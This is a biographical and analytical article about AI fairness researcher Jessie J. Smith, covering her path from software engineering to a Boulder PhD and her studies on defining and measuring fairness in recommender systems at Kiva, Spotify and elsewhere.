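# Jessie J. Smith: career in AI fairness research and the Radical AI podcast

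## From software engineering to a doctorate in Boulder

Jessie J. Smith (Jess) is a data scientist and AI ethics researcher. She is known for her research into how companies can define and measure fairness in recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks songs, posts, jobs or loans for each user, and for the Radical AI podcast, which she co-founded and co-hosted from 2020 to 2023. She trained as a software engineer, earned a PhD in Information Science at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2025, and then took a job at Spotify. CU Boulder's *Jessie J. Smith*, her university profile, describes her research problem as how to measure something "inherently unobservable and contested".

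### Cal Poly and the ethics class

Smith studied software engineering at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly) and graduated in 2018. For most of that time she expected to become a developer. According to the interview notes in Datacast's *AI Ethics, Open Data, and Recommendations Fairness with Jessie Smith*, she had no plan to go to graduate school in her first three years, and internships at GoDaddy, the web-hosting company, persuaded her not to become a developer.

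She credits the change to a coincidence in her timetable. In one semester she took her first data science class in the morning and, in the afternoon, the only ethics course her degree required. One morning the data science professor taught the class to build a web scraper, a program that copies information from websites automatically. That afternoon the ethics professor explained why scraping could be wrong. In *Jessie Smith co-designing AI*, an interview for the Machine Ethics podcast (Byford and Smith, 2020), she said it troubled her that the 30 or so students who had just learned to scrape were not in the ethics class. On another podcast, The Good Robot, she told a milder version of the story, in which scraping is unethical if people do it the wrong way. She added that her training had taught her to ask how to make things, but never why or whether to make them.

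Smith says she has told this story "a million times", so the details may have become neater in the retelling. There is little doubt, though, that the class influenced her. In her doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) thanks Nicholas Sakellariou for a computer ethics class that made her want to continue studying. She also thanks Dennis Sun, her first research adviser, who introduced her to machine learning fairness, the study of whether systems that learn from data treat people fairly.

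Her undergraduate research, like her later work, combined computing and ethics. As a research assistant in Cal Poly's Ethics and Emerging Sciences Group, part of the philosophy department, she examined predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. The philosophers worked on the harms, and she, as the group's technologist, told them which concerns were realistic from a programmer's point of view. She also surveyed how researchers were using fairness metrics to counter algorithmic bias.

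Smith also took part in Colombia's open data movement, which presses governments to publish their data for anyone to use. She told Datacast that a government earns people's trust by showing them what it is doing, and that a country makes more progress when people trust its government. She saw three obstacles. Some holders of data will not share it, others collect it without a common format, and a dataset with large gaps can lead people to false conclusions that look objective. A different form of this last concern appears in her fairness research.

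### Information science and the two labs

In Smith's final undergraduate year, Alex Boyd explained to her what a PhD was and encouraged her to try for one. She wrote to researchers she had never met, and two of them, Hanna Wallach and Abbie Jacobs, answered and introduced her to information science. Much of the theory in Smith's dissertation comes from work on measuring fairness that Jacobs and Wallach published in 2021.

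Smith writes that she would never have found the Boulder programme without the Medium articles of Casey Fiesler, a professor there. Smith does not name the articles, but Fiesler was then writing for general readers about the same gap Smith had noticed at Cal Poly. Fiesler's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a December 2018 essay on what the technology industry's ethics crisis revealed about computer science teaching.

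Information science is hard to define, and Smith has joked that she does not know what it means either. She describes her research as bridging computer science and the social sciences. In a single project, a student in the field can alter a ranking algorithm and interview the people whose songs or loans it ranks.

Smith's two advisers had different specialties. Fiesler holds a PhD in human-centered computing and a law degree, and directs the Internet Rules Lab, which studies technology ethics, law and online communities. Smith's qualitative methods, interviews and co-design, came from Fiesler. Co-design means designing a system or a metric together with the people it affects. Fiesler's lab also practises what its members call ethical speculation, which means thinking through how people might misuse a technology before building it.

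Robin Burke, who helped found the field of personalized recommendation, brought technical expertise. According to a CU Boulder biography, Burke moved to the department from DePaul University in 2019. Burke's group, That Recommender Systems Lab, studies how to build the aims of several groups into one system. Smith writes that Burke introduced her to recommender systems, so her dissertation topic came from the lab she joined rather than from plans she had when she arrived.

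Fiesler and Burke co-chaired the dissertation committee. The other members were Jed Brubaker, whose theory class Smith specifically mentions in her acknowledgments; Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who mentored her through her first internship as a doctoral student; and Michael Madaio, whose studies of fairness work inside companies she cites throughout the dissertation.

### Dates

Fiesler's *News Archive*, a running log on her website, recorded the main steps of the doctorate as they happened. Stewart (2022) announced the Google award on behalf of the college in *INFO Grads Join Big Tech Fellowships*. The university's repository record for Smith gives the date of the dissertation.

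| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Bachelor's degree in software engineering, Cal Poly |
| Autumn 2019 | Start of the PhD (inferred) |
| Autumn 2022 | Start of the Google PhD Fellowship in recommender systems |
| 19 April 2023 | Successful dissertation proposal |
| 2023 | Master's degree, University of Colorado Boulder |
| 25 March 2025 | Official date of the dissertation |
| 9 May 2025 | Graduation |

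Smith started the doctorate in 2019, although Stewart calls her a "third-year candidate" in September 2022, which would put her arrival in 2020. By April 2020 she already had a workshop paper with Burke and Nasim Sonboli, another Boulder doctoral student, on what users think of fairness in recommender systems. She also told Byford that she had begun a science fiction series in autumn 2019 with a colleague from her own year of the programme. A CU Boulder profile still online in April 2024 puts her in her fifth year, which also fits a 2019 start.

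The fellowship offered two to three years of support. Fellows get money and access to Google's researchers while continuing their own projects, and they do not necessarily work for the company. Smith told Stewart that Google had been "kind of infamous" for its history with AI ethics research, and said she saw the award as a sign that large technology companies now thought such research mattered.

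The dissertation kept its main title, *Measuring the Immeasurable*, but its subtitle changed between proposal and graduation. In April 2023 the subtitle began "Co-Designing Best Practices". The final one begins "Perspectives on Best Practices", omits the word "multistakeholder" and adds "machine learning". Both include the word "operationalizing". Operationalizing fairness means turning an idea of fairness into something a team can measure and act on.

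### One playlist, two verdicts

Smith's favourite illustration of the difficulty is a music service. To use invented numbers, suppose the service recommends ten songs a day to each listener. Half of the musicians in its catalogue are newcomers, but they get only 10% of plays, partly because the service has rarely recommended them. It uses past plays to predict what each listener will enjoy, so every list has nine songs by established musicians and one by a newcomer.

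In this vocabulary, the listeners are consumers, who receive recommendations, and the musicians are providers, whose items the system recommends. To check whether the service treats either group fairly, a team needs a fairness metric, which is a number calculated from the system's data that stands in for one definition of fairness.

To measure fairness to listeners, the team might count how many of the ten songs people play to the end, and compare younger listeners with older ones. If both groups finish six songs, the gap is zero and the ranking is fair to listeners by that metric. To measure fairness to musicians, the team might compare the newcomers' share of the places (10%) with their share of the catalogue (50%). That gap is 40 percentage points, so the same ranking is unfair to musicians by this second metric.

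One possible fix is re-ranking, which Smith described to Byford as reordering a finished list to account for fairness and for how much variety the listener will tolerate. If newcomers get five of the ten places, the gap between musicians closes. But younger listeners might then finish five songs and older listeners only three, which would create a new gap between listeners. Researchers use the term "multistakeholder fairness" for fairness judged for several affected groups at once, and one ranking may not be able to satisfy all of them.

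Providers' interests can also conflict with one another. In CU Boulder's *Algorithms aren’t fair. Robin Burke wants to change that*, Burke's collaborator Nicholas Mattei of Tulane University warns that being fair to one group may mean being unfair to another, since promoting one underrepresented group of musicians can disadvantage a different one. The same article cites a study in which a popular music recommendation algorithm was far more likely to recommend men than women, in an industry where only about a quarter of the artists in the Billboard 100 are women or gender minorities.

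Most early research on machine learning fairness dealt with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Smith draws on a survey that Burke wrote with Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) to list how recommendation differs. Places in a ranking are scarce, so one provider's gain is another's loss. The system makes repeated decisions over time and tailors them to each user, whose own tastes may introduce unfairness. There is also usually no correct answer to check a recommendation against, because whether a song suits someone is a matter of taste.

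### Why fairness resists measurement

Smith makes two separate complaints about fairness as a thing to measure, and the playlist illustrates both.

She calls it contested because people hold different and defensible ideas of what it is. The original list, with one newcomer in ten, is very unfair to newcomers if places should match their share of the catalogue. But a team could argue that places should follow what listeners are likely to enjoy. If the system predicts that newcomers' songs will attract 10% of plays, then 10% of the places is fair. Specialists call the first standard statistical parity and associate the second with equal opportunity. An obvious objection to the second here is that the prediction rests on plays the service itself helped to produce, but that is an argument about what musicians deserve, which no metric can settle.

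The disagreement predates machine learning. In her history of the field, Smith writes that researchers began to define fairness formally in the late 1960s and developed statistical criteria in the 1970s, then abandoned many of these efforts because nobody could say when to prefer one definition over another. Computer scientists returned to the problem from 2008, and by the late 2010s they had produced so many metrics that companies had trouble choosing among them.

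Smith also complains that nobody can observe fairness directly. Log files record plays, skips and positions in a list, but not whether people were treated fairly. A team therefore has to pick a proxy it can measure and assume that the proxy tracks what it cares about. That assumption may fail for some people more than others. Smith borrows an example about reading time. If older users read more slowly, a system that treats minutes on a page as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are, and comparisons between age groups will be wrong.

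Her remedy is measurement theory, a set of methods that social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly. The team first writes down which idea of fairness it means, what it will count, and why it believes the two go together. It then tests whether the number captures the chosen definition and nothing else, and whether it agrees with earlier measures of the same idea. If it doesn't agree, the team checks whether anyone can justify the difference. Another check, which she takes from Jacobs and Wallach, examines what happens to the world once people start acting on the number.

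Smith takes seriously the objection that something as hard to define as fairness shouldn't be measured at all. She accepts that declining to build a system is legitimate when no suitable metric exists and the risk is high, but she thinks people in companies seldom have that choice. Somebody will rank the songs anyway, so she asks practitioners, the people who build, manage or shape machine learning systems in industry, to study the consequences of each option, choose one and take responsibility for it. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to be useful to engineers, but it concedes a lot, because it takes the product's existence as given and leaves the final choice of definition mostly to the company.

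### The plan of the dissertation

Across her dissertation, Smith asks how people should make fairness measurable in real recommender systems. She collects the views of the people involved through five interview and focus-group studies with more than 100 participants, and doesn't offer her own definition of fairness.

Two of the studies are about users, which she uses to mean both consumers and providers. One examines what kinds of fairness consumers want and how they think a service should explain its choices to them, with the microlending site Kiva as the example. In the other, content creators and dating app users, as providers, help design metrics based on their own experiences of unfair treatment. Two more studies are about practitioners. One examines how Kiva staff define fairness in light of their organization's values, and the other examines how practitioners at Spotify choose a metric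 once they have a definition. In the last study, experts in machine learning fairness describe what good practice can look like under business constraints. Her term "pragmatic fairness" comes from this study and means the path from those constraints to evaluations that are imperfect but satisfactory.

She already had much of this in mind in the 2020 interview with Byford. She described asking listeners what fair treatment would mean to them, then asking musicians and video creators, and then taking their conflicting wishes to the engineers, with a businessman present to speak for the bottom line. She spoke of "having everyone in the room". The five studies cover nearly all of those people, but one group at a time.

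## Doctoral research with users, creators and microlending staff

The first three studies in Smith's dissertation are about people outside the big technology companies: students who receive recommendations, people who post videos or dating profiles, and the staff of Kiva, a nonprofit microlender in San Francisco. The student study also uses Kiva as its case.

Members of the public choose small loans on Kiva's website and lend towards them in sums such as $25. The site recommends borrowers to lenders, so in Smith's terms the lenders are consumers and the borrowers are providers. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2022, 2.1 million lenders had lent $1.82 billion through Kiva to 4.5 million borrowers in 79 countries, with a repayment rate of 96.4%.

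A loan typically stays on the site for thirty days or until lenders have covered it, so its place on the page matters. Outside the United States, though, local organizations called lending partners often pay the borrower before the loan appears online, then use the lenders' money to reimburse themselves. If such a loan attracts no lenders, the partner's future borrowers are the most likely to suffer, not the current one.

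### Explaining fairness to 30 students

People usually expect recommendations to reflect only their own tastes, so a service that also reorders the list to be fairer to providers has to decide what to tell users. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Nasim Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at Boulder about this problem, half of them in computing or information science and half in other subjects. Sonboli and Smith contributed equally to the paper. Smith says in her dissertation that she conducted several of the interviews, led the coding of all the transcripts and shared the writing.

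Each interview began with the student's "folk theories", the informal explanations people form of what a technology does. Some were quite accurate. One student reasoned that if many people who bought a hammock also bought a sleeping bag, the system would recommend sleeping bags to other hammock buyers. This is roughly collaborative filtering, a standard technique that predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people. But very few students had considered that a system could be unfair to providers. After a short discussion, many said this mattered to them, though most still weren't sure how it would change their own recommendations.

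The students then imagined that they were lenders on Kiva and that the site had changed their list of borrowers for the sake of fairness. The interviewers showed them three designs. One had no explanation. Another had a general notice at the top of the page that fairness goals might have altered some recommendations. The most detailed design had a separate explanation for every loan that had moved up the list. The interviewers also asked about a switch that would let lenders choose between a personalized list and a fair one.

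Most students rejected the page with no explanation, but neither of the other two was a clear favorite. Several preferred one general notice, and some of them wanted the option to read more, for example about why a particular region struggles to attract loans. Many would accept an explanation on each loan if it was short and in plain language.

Students said they would trust the system more if Kiva stated its goals and explained the reasons for them. Their main worry was manipulation. One student called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted a brief notice followed by the whole list, with no loans singled out. The most detailed design is open to this objection because it labels promoted loans. The switch would address the objection, but fairness-aware recommendation wouldn't help the borrowers it is meant for when lenders turned it off.

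Sonboli and colleagues recommend that an explanation define the system's fairness objective, give the motive for it, and avoid pushing users towards a choice. The last is difficult because the system reorders the list to get people to choose items they might otherwise pass over, so even a neutral explanation can appear on a page that steers them.

The study recorded what students said would earn their trust, but it did not measure trust or whether anyone lent differently. The researchers acknowledge that people interviewed face to face about a charity may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and they suggest anonymous surveys or experiments as a check. The students were pretending to be lenders, but the 2023 Kiva paper by Smith and colleagues calls them lenders when it credits Sonboli and Smith with finding that they liked a small pop-up explanation of fairness. Smith left that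 claim out when she adapted the paper for her dissertation.

### Designing metrics with creators and dating app users

Smith, Satwani and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had designed fairness metrics for recommendation with the people who experience the unfairness. In *Recommend Me?* (2024), they tried designing metrics this way with 13 providers: six who post videos or art on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven who use dating apps. The paper appeared at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Smith designed and ran all the focus groups and led the analysis and writing, so this study reflects her own work more than the other two do.

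Four groups of three or four people, two of creators and two of dating app users, each met for 90 minutes by video call. Participants wrote in a shared document, then discussed what they had written.

Participants first described the platforms they used and how they thought the algorithms worked. Many knew little about the algorithms, which made it hard for them to judge whether a platform had treated them fairly.

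Smith then asked participants about their experiences of unfairness. She did not define fairness for them, so people in the same group may have meant different things by the word. Creators mostly complained about too little exposure. They said small accounts could post the same material as big ones and reach few people, and that platforms buried or removed posts without explanation, including a video of someone dancing fully clothed. Dating app users, by contrast, complained that the apps showed their profiles to people they had asked to exclude. One participant received a racist message from someone outside their stated preferences.

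The researchers collected these experiences into a list of concerns. After a break, each group chose one platform that everyone knew, such as Instagram or Hinge. Each participant wrote fairness goals for it and then a one-sentence definition of fairness.

For the last activity, everyone turned at least one goal into a metric. They had to say what data it would need, which groups of users to compare, and what result would count as fair.

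One creator, who posts movement videos and has more than 10,000 followers, had lost opportunities when a platform suppressed their posts without warning. They set two goals, consistent exposure and clear reasons for removing content, and defined fairness as equal opportunity for all users. Their metric compares the average exposure of accounts from different demographic groups, and a platform counts as fair if the averages are within 5% of each other. To calculate it, a platform would need to know each creator's demographic group and how widely it had shown their posts. The metric doesn't cover the second goal, since a platform could pass without explaining why it took down a video.

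The 5% is also ambiguous. Suppose posts by one group reach 12% of their followers on average and posts by another reach 8%. The platform passes if the 5% refers to percentage points, since the gap is four points, but it fails badly if the 5% is a relative difference, since the first group gets 50% more exposure than the second. Averages can also hide large differences within a group. If one account in ten reaches 80% of its followers and the other nine reach nobody, the group's average is still 8%.

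Participants saw some of these problems themselves. One asked what "arbitrary numbers" they were choosing to stand for success. The movement creator's number may have come partly from the shared document, which gave creators a sample "racism metric" that a platform passes if no race's exposure is more than 10% above the others'. The movement creator's metric has the same form but a stricter limit.

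Another participant pointed out that a platform could meet a target by becoming so unpleasant for a group that people in that group left. Smith and colleagues connect this worry to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Equal exposure would be a poor goal for a dating app, where the harm is being seen by the wrong people. One dating app user proposed that an app is fair if it shows someone's profile to at least 50–60% of the people they want to reach. This definition comes closer to addressing that harm, but an app could meet it by showing the profile to everyone, including people the profile's owner had asked to exclude.

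No metric could resolve some of the disagreements. In one group, an illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which they considered theft, but another participant, who makes such art, thought a ban would be unfair. One dating app user designed a metric that rewards apps for showing people a diverse range of profiles, but warned that greater diversity could match trans users with people who would abuse them.

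A more basic problem with relying on what users want is that a metric designed with them can reflect their prejudices as well as their experience. Earlier researchers had argued that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to ignore people's stated preferences, because those preferences can reflect and amplify discrimination. Several of Smith's participants thought it was unfair for an app to ignore their preferences. Smith and colleagues concede that co-design may be less appropriate when an organization's fairness goals conflict with its users' wishes.

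### Four kinds of fairness at Kiva

For *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Anushka Kathait and Amy Voida interviewed Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries. Smith led the design of the framework and the coding of the transcripts against it. She and Anas Buhayh contributed equally to the paper. Another co-author, Pradeep Ragothaman, was Kiva's head of data science and suggested the first people to interview.

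The paper reports 23 participants, labeled P1 to P23, but leaves out P6 and P10, a lender and an employee of a lending partner who took part in pilot interviews for another study. That would make 21. However, the paper also quotes a P25. If the labels ran to P25, removing the two pilot participants would leave 23, so the total is probably right and the stated label range is probably a mistake. The dissertation repeats the same range.

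The researchers first tried to sort what employees said by the group it concerned, such as lenders or borrowers, but the same concern often applied to several groups. They then sorted the material by the reasoning behind it and settled on four "fairness logics", which are principles that guide how someone puts fairness into practice at work.

| Fairness logic | What counts as fair | Loans to rank higher |
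|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | The best overall result | High-impact loans, or loans with a low risk of default |
| Contract-based | Equal opportunity for borrowers | Loans that lenders tend to neglect |
| Character-based | Money goes to the people lenders consider worthy | Loans that are already popular, or resemble the lender's earlier choices |
| Duty-based | Kiva meets its obligations to everyone involved | Depends on which obligation comes first |

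Kiva employees who reasoned from consequences had different aims. Some wanted to do the most good, and Kiva has an "impact scorecard" that includes the type of loan, the poverty of the country and the lending partner's record. Others wanted to limit losses, since lenders who are repaid are likely to lend the money again. These aims can conflict because the loans that change lives most are often the riskiest.

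Duty-based logic is the weakest of the four categories because it overlaps with the others. One employee thought Kiva had a duty to avoid perpetuating racism, while another described a duty to protect lenders' money. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling this logic "analytically squirrelier" than the rest.

The team organized the transcripts using the four logics, which come from Western moral philosophy by way of machine learning research, so the employees' views unsurprisingly fitted them. The researchers acknowledge the Western bias and mention Ubuntu, an African tradition, as an alternative that no interviewee expressed.

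The most revealing conflict, between contract-based and character-based fairness, sets Kiva's mission against the preferences of its lenders. Kiva exists to reach borrowers whom banks exclude, but lenders have their own ideas about who deserves help. Employees had heard lenders refuse to support a beauty salon because it didn't seem important. Loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia attracted money more slowly than loans in Africa. A borrower's photograph mattered too, and one employee worried about people from cultures where smiling for a camera is less common.

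The example of gender shows how hard it is to say what equal opportunity requires. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, and historically about 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women. On the site, however, women are much more likely than men to get funding. If one place were left at the top of the page, an employee following the contract-based logic might give it to a woman because of global inequality, or to a man because of inequality on Kiva.

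Kiva can't just overrule its lenders, because if they leave there is no money for anyone. One employee said the organization had already found limits to how far it could push them. But deferring to lenders isn't neutral. Another employee rejected the idea that Kiva is only a marketplace where some loans happen to fail, since its staff write the rules and its algorithm determines which borrowers get seen.

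Smith and colleagues suggest several ways to combine the logics, such as giving neglected loans their own row on Kiva's page or varying the weight of each logic by context. They also suggest inferring which logic a lender has followed in the past and personalizing the page to match. This seems risky because a lender who has always judged borrowers by their photographs would get a page designed for that, and some employees already feared that the system would reinforce lenders' biases. The study did not test any of these designs, and it relied on employees' impressions of lenders and borrowers because neither group took part.

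### What small samples can support

All three studies are small, and their participants weren't representative. The students came from one university. The focus group participants came from open calls and personal networks, and most were White women. Kiva is a single organization that talks about fairness more openly than most. It is unclear how much a company with millions of users could learn from these studies.

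Smith accepts that her results do not generalize, but argues that qualitative research is meant instead to understand what an experience means to the people who have it, including details that a large quantitative study might miss. She also notes that the average sample in qualitative studies of human-computer interaction is 12. That shows her samples are normal for the field, but not that they are large enough.

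Smith changed her position on theoretical saturation, the point where further interviews stop producing new themes. In the 2023 paper, she and her colleagues say they recruited Kiva employees until they reached it. In her dissertation, she does not claim saturation for any of her studies, arguing that it is neither the goal of her method nor possible to establish, because the themes are partly the researcher's interpretation and someone else might find different ones.

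Her defence works well for some findings. A handful of dating app users is enough to show that more exposure doesn't guarantee fairness, though people who design recommender systems sometimes assume it does. Her defence works less well when she generalizes anyway. She suggests that telling users about fairness efforts builds trust and therefore makes business sense, but the opinions of 30 students can't establish that. She also reports that participants clearly wanted to be included in designing for fairness, but admits that people who volunteer for such studies may care about it more than most.

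The biggest gap is that nobody in these studies used a co-designed metric on a real platform. Smith says the approach shows promise but that she has "yet to implement" it, and she expects new problems when someone does. One predictable problem is that a platform would have to ask its creators for personal details such as race and gender to calculate the movement creator's metric, and some would refuse.

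## Internships, industry studies and the job at Spotify

Smith did much of her remaining research in or about companies. CU Boulder's profile of her lists five internships, at Microsoft, Spotify, Apple, Adobe and the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle. It names her team at each but gives no dates.

Smith's first doctoral internship seems to have been at Microsoft, because her mentor, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, worked there. They wrote *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) with three other Microsoft researchers, and Smith did most of the research for it as an intern. The paper appeared in June 2022 and cites nothing later than 2021, so she was probably at Microsoft in 2021.

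The Spotify internship led to *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* by Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023). Smith and Lex Beattie wrote a related paper in 2022, which suggests that Smith was at Spotify by then. The order of the other three internships is unclear, and the profile's list doesn't establish it, since it puts Microsoft fourth.

| Employer | Team | Date | Public output |
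|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) | Probably 2021 | *REAL ML* |
| Spotify | Algorithmic Impact | Probably 2022 | Study of how staff choose fairness metrics |
| Apple | Machine Learning Robustness | Not public | None known |
| Adobe | Harm and bias evaluation | Not public | None known |
| Allen Institute for AI | Ethics & Society | Not public | None confirmed |

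*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, a January 2025 paper listed in Smith's CSAuthors bibliography, may have come out of the Allen Institute internship. Its subject would suit the institute's Ethics & Society team, but the listing does not connect the paper to the team.

### Helping researchers admit limitations

The Microsoft project was about researchers rather than products. Smith and her colleagues defined a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. Machine learning papers rarely discussed limitations at the time, and the team knew of no major publication venue in the field that required authors to discuss them.

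REAL ML (Recognizing, Exploring, and Articulating Limitations in Machine Learning) is a set of instructions with a worksheet for authors to use while writing up a finished project. It takes at least an hour and 45 minutes to complete.

One researcher in the study had tested a model only on Western music. With REAL ML, they would start from the source of the problem, their choice of dataset. They would then pick a type of limitation from a list of seven, probably generalizability, which concerns whether results hold in other contexts. Next they would list alternatives, such as adding music from other traditions, with the pros and cons of each. They would also consider what different readers need to know. An engineer building a service for listeners in India, for example, would want a warning that the results might not hold there. Finally, they would draft a limitations section. In reality,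 this researcher could have written two more pages about the limitation but thought a machine learning audience would find them a waste of time.

The team began with a prototype of three lists: types of limitation, decisions that can cause them, and questions to ask about each one. Smith and colleagues then interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, each of whom applied the current version to a paper they had already made public. The team revised the tool as the interviews progressed and gave later participants less help. Six specialists from neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, also reviewed it. Lastly, four researchers used a nearly final version on their unpublished papers without help.

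One design question was whether people should first see the types of limitation or think about sources. Those who saw the types first stuck too closely to the examples. Starting with sources, such as a lack of time, a failed experiment or a decision about data, led to more open brainstorming.

In the interviews, more than half of the participants also raised the fear that admitting limitations would get their papers rejected, a problem that a worksheet can't fix. One had left out limitations with potentially harmful effects on society because other papers in the field didn't mention such things. REAL ML says in its introduction that disclosing limitations may improve a paper's chances with reviewers, but it offers no evidence for this.

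All four final testers said the tool left them better prepared to write about limitations. They worked at the team's institutions or collaborated closely with people there, and Smith and colleagues say a larger evaluation is still needed. The result suggests REAL ML helps willing authors write a limitations section, but it is unclear whether it changes what nervous authors publish. Several participants suggested giving reviewers a version too.

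### Choosing a metric at Spotify

Spotify already had a procedure for finding possible harms, in which the people responsible for a product review it for problems that could affect listeners or creators. *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, a company post from September 2022, reports that staff had assessed more than a hundred systems in less than a year. An assessment might raise the concern that newcomers get too little attention, but the team would still need a metric to track it.

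Smith collected 42 papers on fairness in ranking and recommendation, then kept only those that introduced a new metric and made assumptions a large service could meet. For instance, she excluded papers that required a known correct ranking. Of the 24 papers left, 14 had metrics for providers, nine had metrics for consumers and one had both. She arranged the metrics in a decision tree, modelled on existing tools for simpler yes-or-no systems.

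A team enters the tree with a harm in mind and answers a series of questions. Take the newcomers on the music service again:

1. Does the harm fall on consumers or providers? It falls on musicians, who are providers.
2. Is the team concerned with individuals or groups? It is concerned with newcomers as a group.
3. Does it want to look at one group or compare several? It wants to compare newcomers with established musicians.
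4. Is the problem who gets recommended across the whole service, or where people appear in a ranking? The team cares about the ranking.
5. Should the top of the list contain a set proportion of newcomers, or should each group's exposure match its relevance to listeners?

The last choice can reverse the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the quota is at least three newcomers in the top ten. Each song by an established musician has a relevance score of 0.8, and each song by a newcomer scores 0.7. The songs get 20, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 8, 5, 4 and 3% of listeners' attention, from first place to tenth. A list passes the exposure metric if newcomers' share of attention is within five percentage points of their share of the list's total relevance.

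| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' places | 8, 9 and 10 | 4 and 8 |
| Quota of three | Pass | Fail |
| Newcomers' share of attention | 12% | 17% |
| Newcomers' share of relevance | 27% | 18% |
| Exposure matches relevance | Fail | Pass |

Sorting these ten songs by score would produce List A. The newcomers are only slightly less relevant, but they end up at the bottom, where few people listen. The quota doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on position. In List B, the two newcomers get about as much attention as their scores justify, but this simple version of the exposure metric doesn't count newcomers left off the list. A team worried about obscurity might reasonably want both metrics, though the tree leads to only one.

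Smith tested the tree in 15 interviews with Spotify staff who worked on recommendations, including engineers, data scientists and product managers. Each chose a system they knew and a harm it might cause, then worked through the tree with her. She took notes instead of recording, to protect their privacy, and revised the tree five times during the interviews.

Four people said that choosing between individual and group fairness was one of their easiest decisions, yet all four picked the option that seemed to fit their problem less well. One of them wanted to know whether stereotypes affected providers from different countries differently, which calls for comparing groups, but chose individual fairness. Smith judged the fit by definitions in the research literature, so the mismatches may partly be disagreements about vocabulary. Four people found the choice between ranking and overall distribution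 the hardest, and three of them didn't understand some of the technical terms.

Another participant chose a path about "utility" because the company already used that word for business goals, which would make it easier to persuade a product manager. Smith accepts this as a valid consideration, since a metric nobody understands is unlikely to change a decision. But people can then choose a metric because it sounds familiar, even if another would detect the harm better.

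Most of these people wanted help with such choices from fairness experts, user researchers, product managers or business leaders. One was less hopeful, having seen individual engineers left to decide at a previous workplace.

The study did not compare people who used the tree with people who didn't, so it can't show that the tree leads to better choices. Smith also concedes that the tree's either-or questions may have caused some of the difficulty. She presents the tree as a starting point for research. She concludes that guidance should help people weigh the consequences of a metric, because several metrics may suit the same problem equally well.

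### Settling for good enough

Even a team that knows which metric it wants may be unable to use it. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), written with Madaio and colleagues, Smith interviewed 21 experts, 10 from universities and 11 from industry, about how companies evaluate fairness. She describes them as machine learning fairness experts, but specialists in recommender systems could take part without any background in fairness.

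In her dissertation, Smith describes the obstacles more fully and groups them into three constraints, one of which is competing interests. The people who evaluate fairness often work separately from those who build the model, and the builders want to release it quickly. One evaluator described being told to come back in three to six months.

A lack of power or access also constrains evaluators. Managers may define fairness before an evaluator is involved. Evaluators often lack the demographic data they need to compare groups, and asking users about an unreleased feature can be too great a publicity risk.

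Evaluators also have to win support from company leaders, which usually means choosing a simple metric and showing that fairness work helps the business, or at least does it little harm. One participant said that a team that brings in no revenue disappears, along with its fairness work.

People respond to these constraints by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for seeking a good-enough outcome when the best one is out of reach. Smith calls this way of working pragmatic fairness.

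One participant who worked on a social media feed explained how such a compromise could work. The team sets a limit on how much viewers' engagement may fall, then, within that limit, makes the system as fair as it can to the people who post. To use invented numbers, suppose the limit is 0.5% and one group of creators gets 20 percentage points less exposure than another. One new model would cut the gap to 5 points but reduce engagement by 0.8%. Another would cut it only to 15 points but reduce engagement by 0.4%, so the team releases that one. Smith suggests that in an ideal setting the company might instead set a minimum level of fairness and pursue its business goals only as far as that minimum allowed.

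### Does pragmatic fairness excuse weak evaluation?

Smith sets no minimum standard for an evaluation. If an evaluation counts as satisfactory when it is the best a team could do under its constraints, a company can lower the standard by tightening the constraints.

Some of her examples show how limited fairness checks could be. One team without access to users set up test accounts for imagined people, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to them. Other teams learn about problems from complaints on social media, after the harm has happened. Others, lacking demographic data, use the Gini coefficient, a measure of how unequally a platform distributes something such as exposure. It can show that a few musicians get most of the plays, but not whether most women are among those who get few, because it would stay the same if men and women swapped places.

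Smith admits that mock accounts, simplified metrics and waiting for complaints all risk making harm worse. Her main defence is that imperfect work is better than none. She draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argues that people can make an existing society less unjust without first working out what a perfectly just one would be. She also cites Fazelpour and Lipton's argument that metrics designed for an ideal world can be useless or harmful in the actual one. But she warns that too much pragmatism could reinforce existing power structures, and she doesn't want it to replace more ambitious work.

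The comparison with doing nothing is fair when that is the real alternative. Sometimes the alternative is a stronger test, and a company that has passed a weak one can cite the result as a reason not to run it. Sen's argument also depends on being able to tell which of two states of affairs is more just, and a poor metric may not show that.

Smith's best answer comes from the improvements she collects from participants. One expert suggests writing out in plain English what a rise or fall in the metric would mean to someone the system affects, and looking for ways to improve the metric without advancing the original goal. On List A, for example, a service could meet the newcomer quota with three songs that hardly anyone reaches. These checks take little effort and need no demographic data, so most constraints don't justify skipping them. Smith offers them only as improvements, but her idea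 would be much harder to abuse if she required them before an evaluation could be called satisfactory.

### The view from the engineering teams

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check on Smith's account. It reports 2022 interviews with 11 technical practitioners who build recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness.

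Many of the findings agree with Smith's. These practitioners also struggled to define fairness and to choose between groups with conflicting interests. Yan and colleagues add that lack of time forces a choice even when aims don't conflict. For example, helping job seekers and helping advertisers might be compatible goals, but a team might only have time to work on one.

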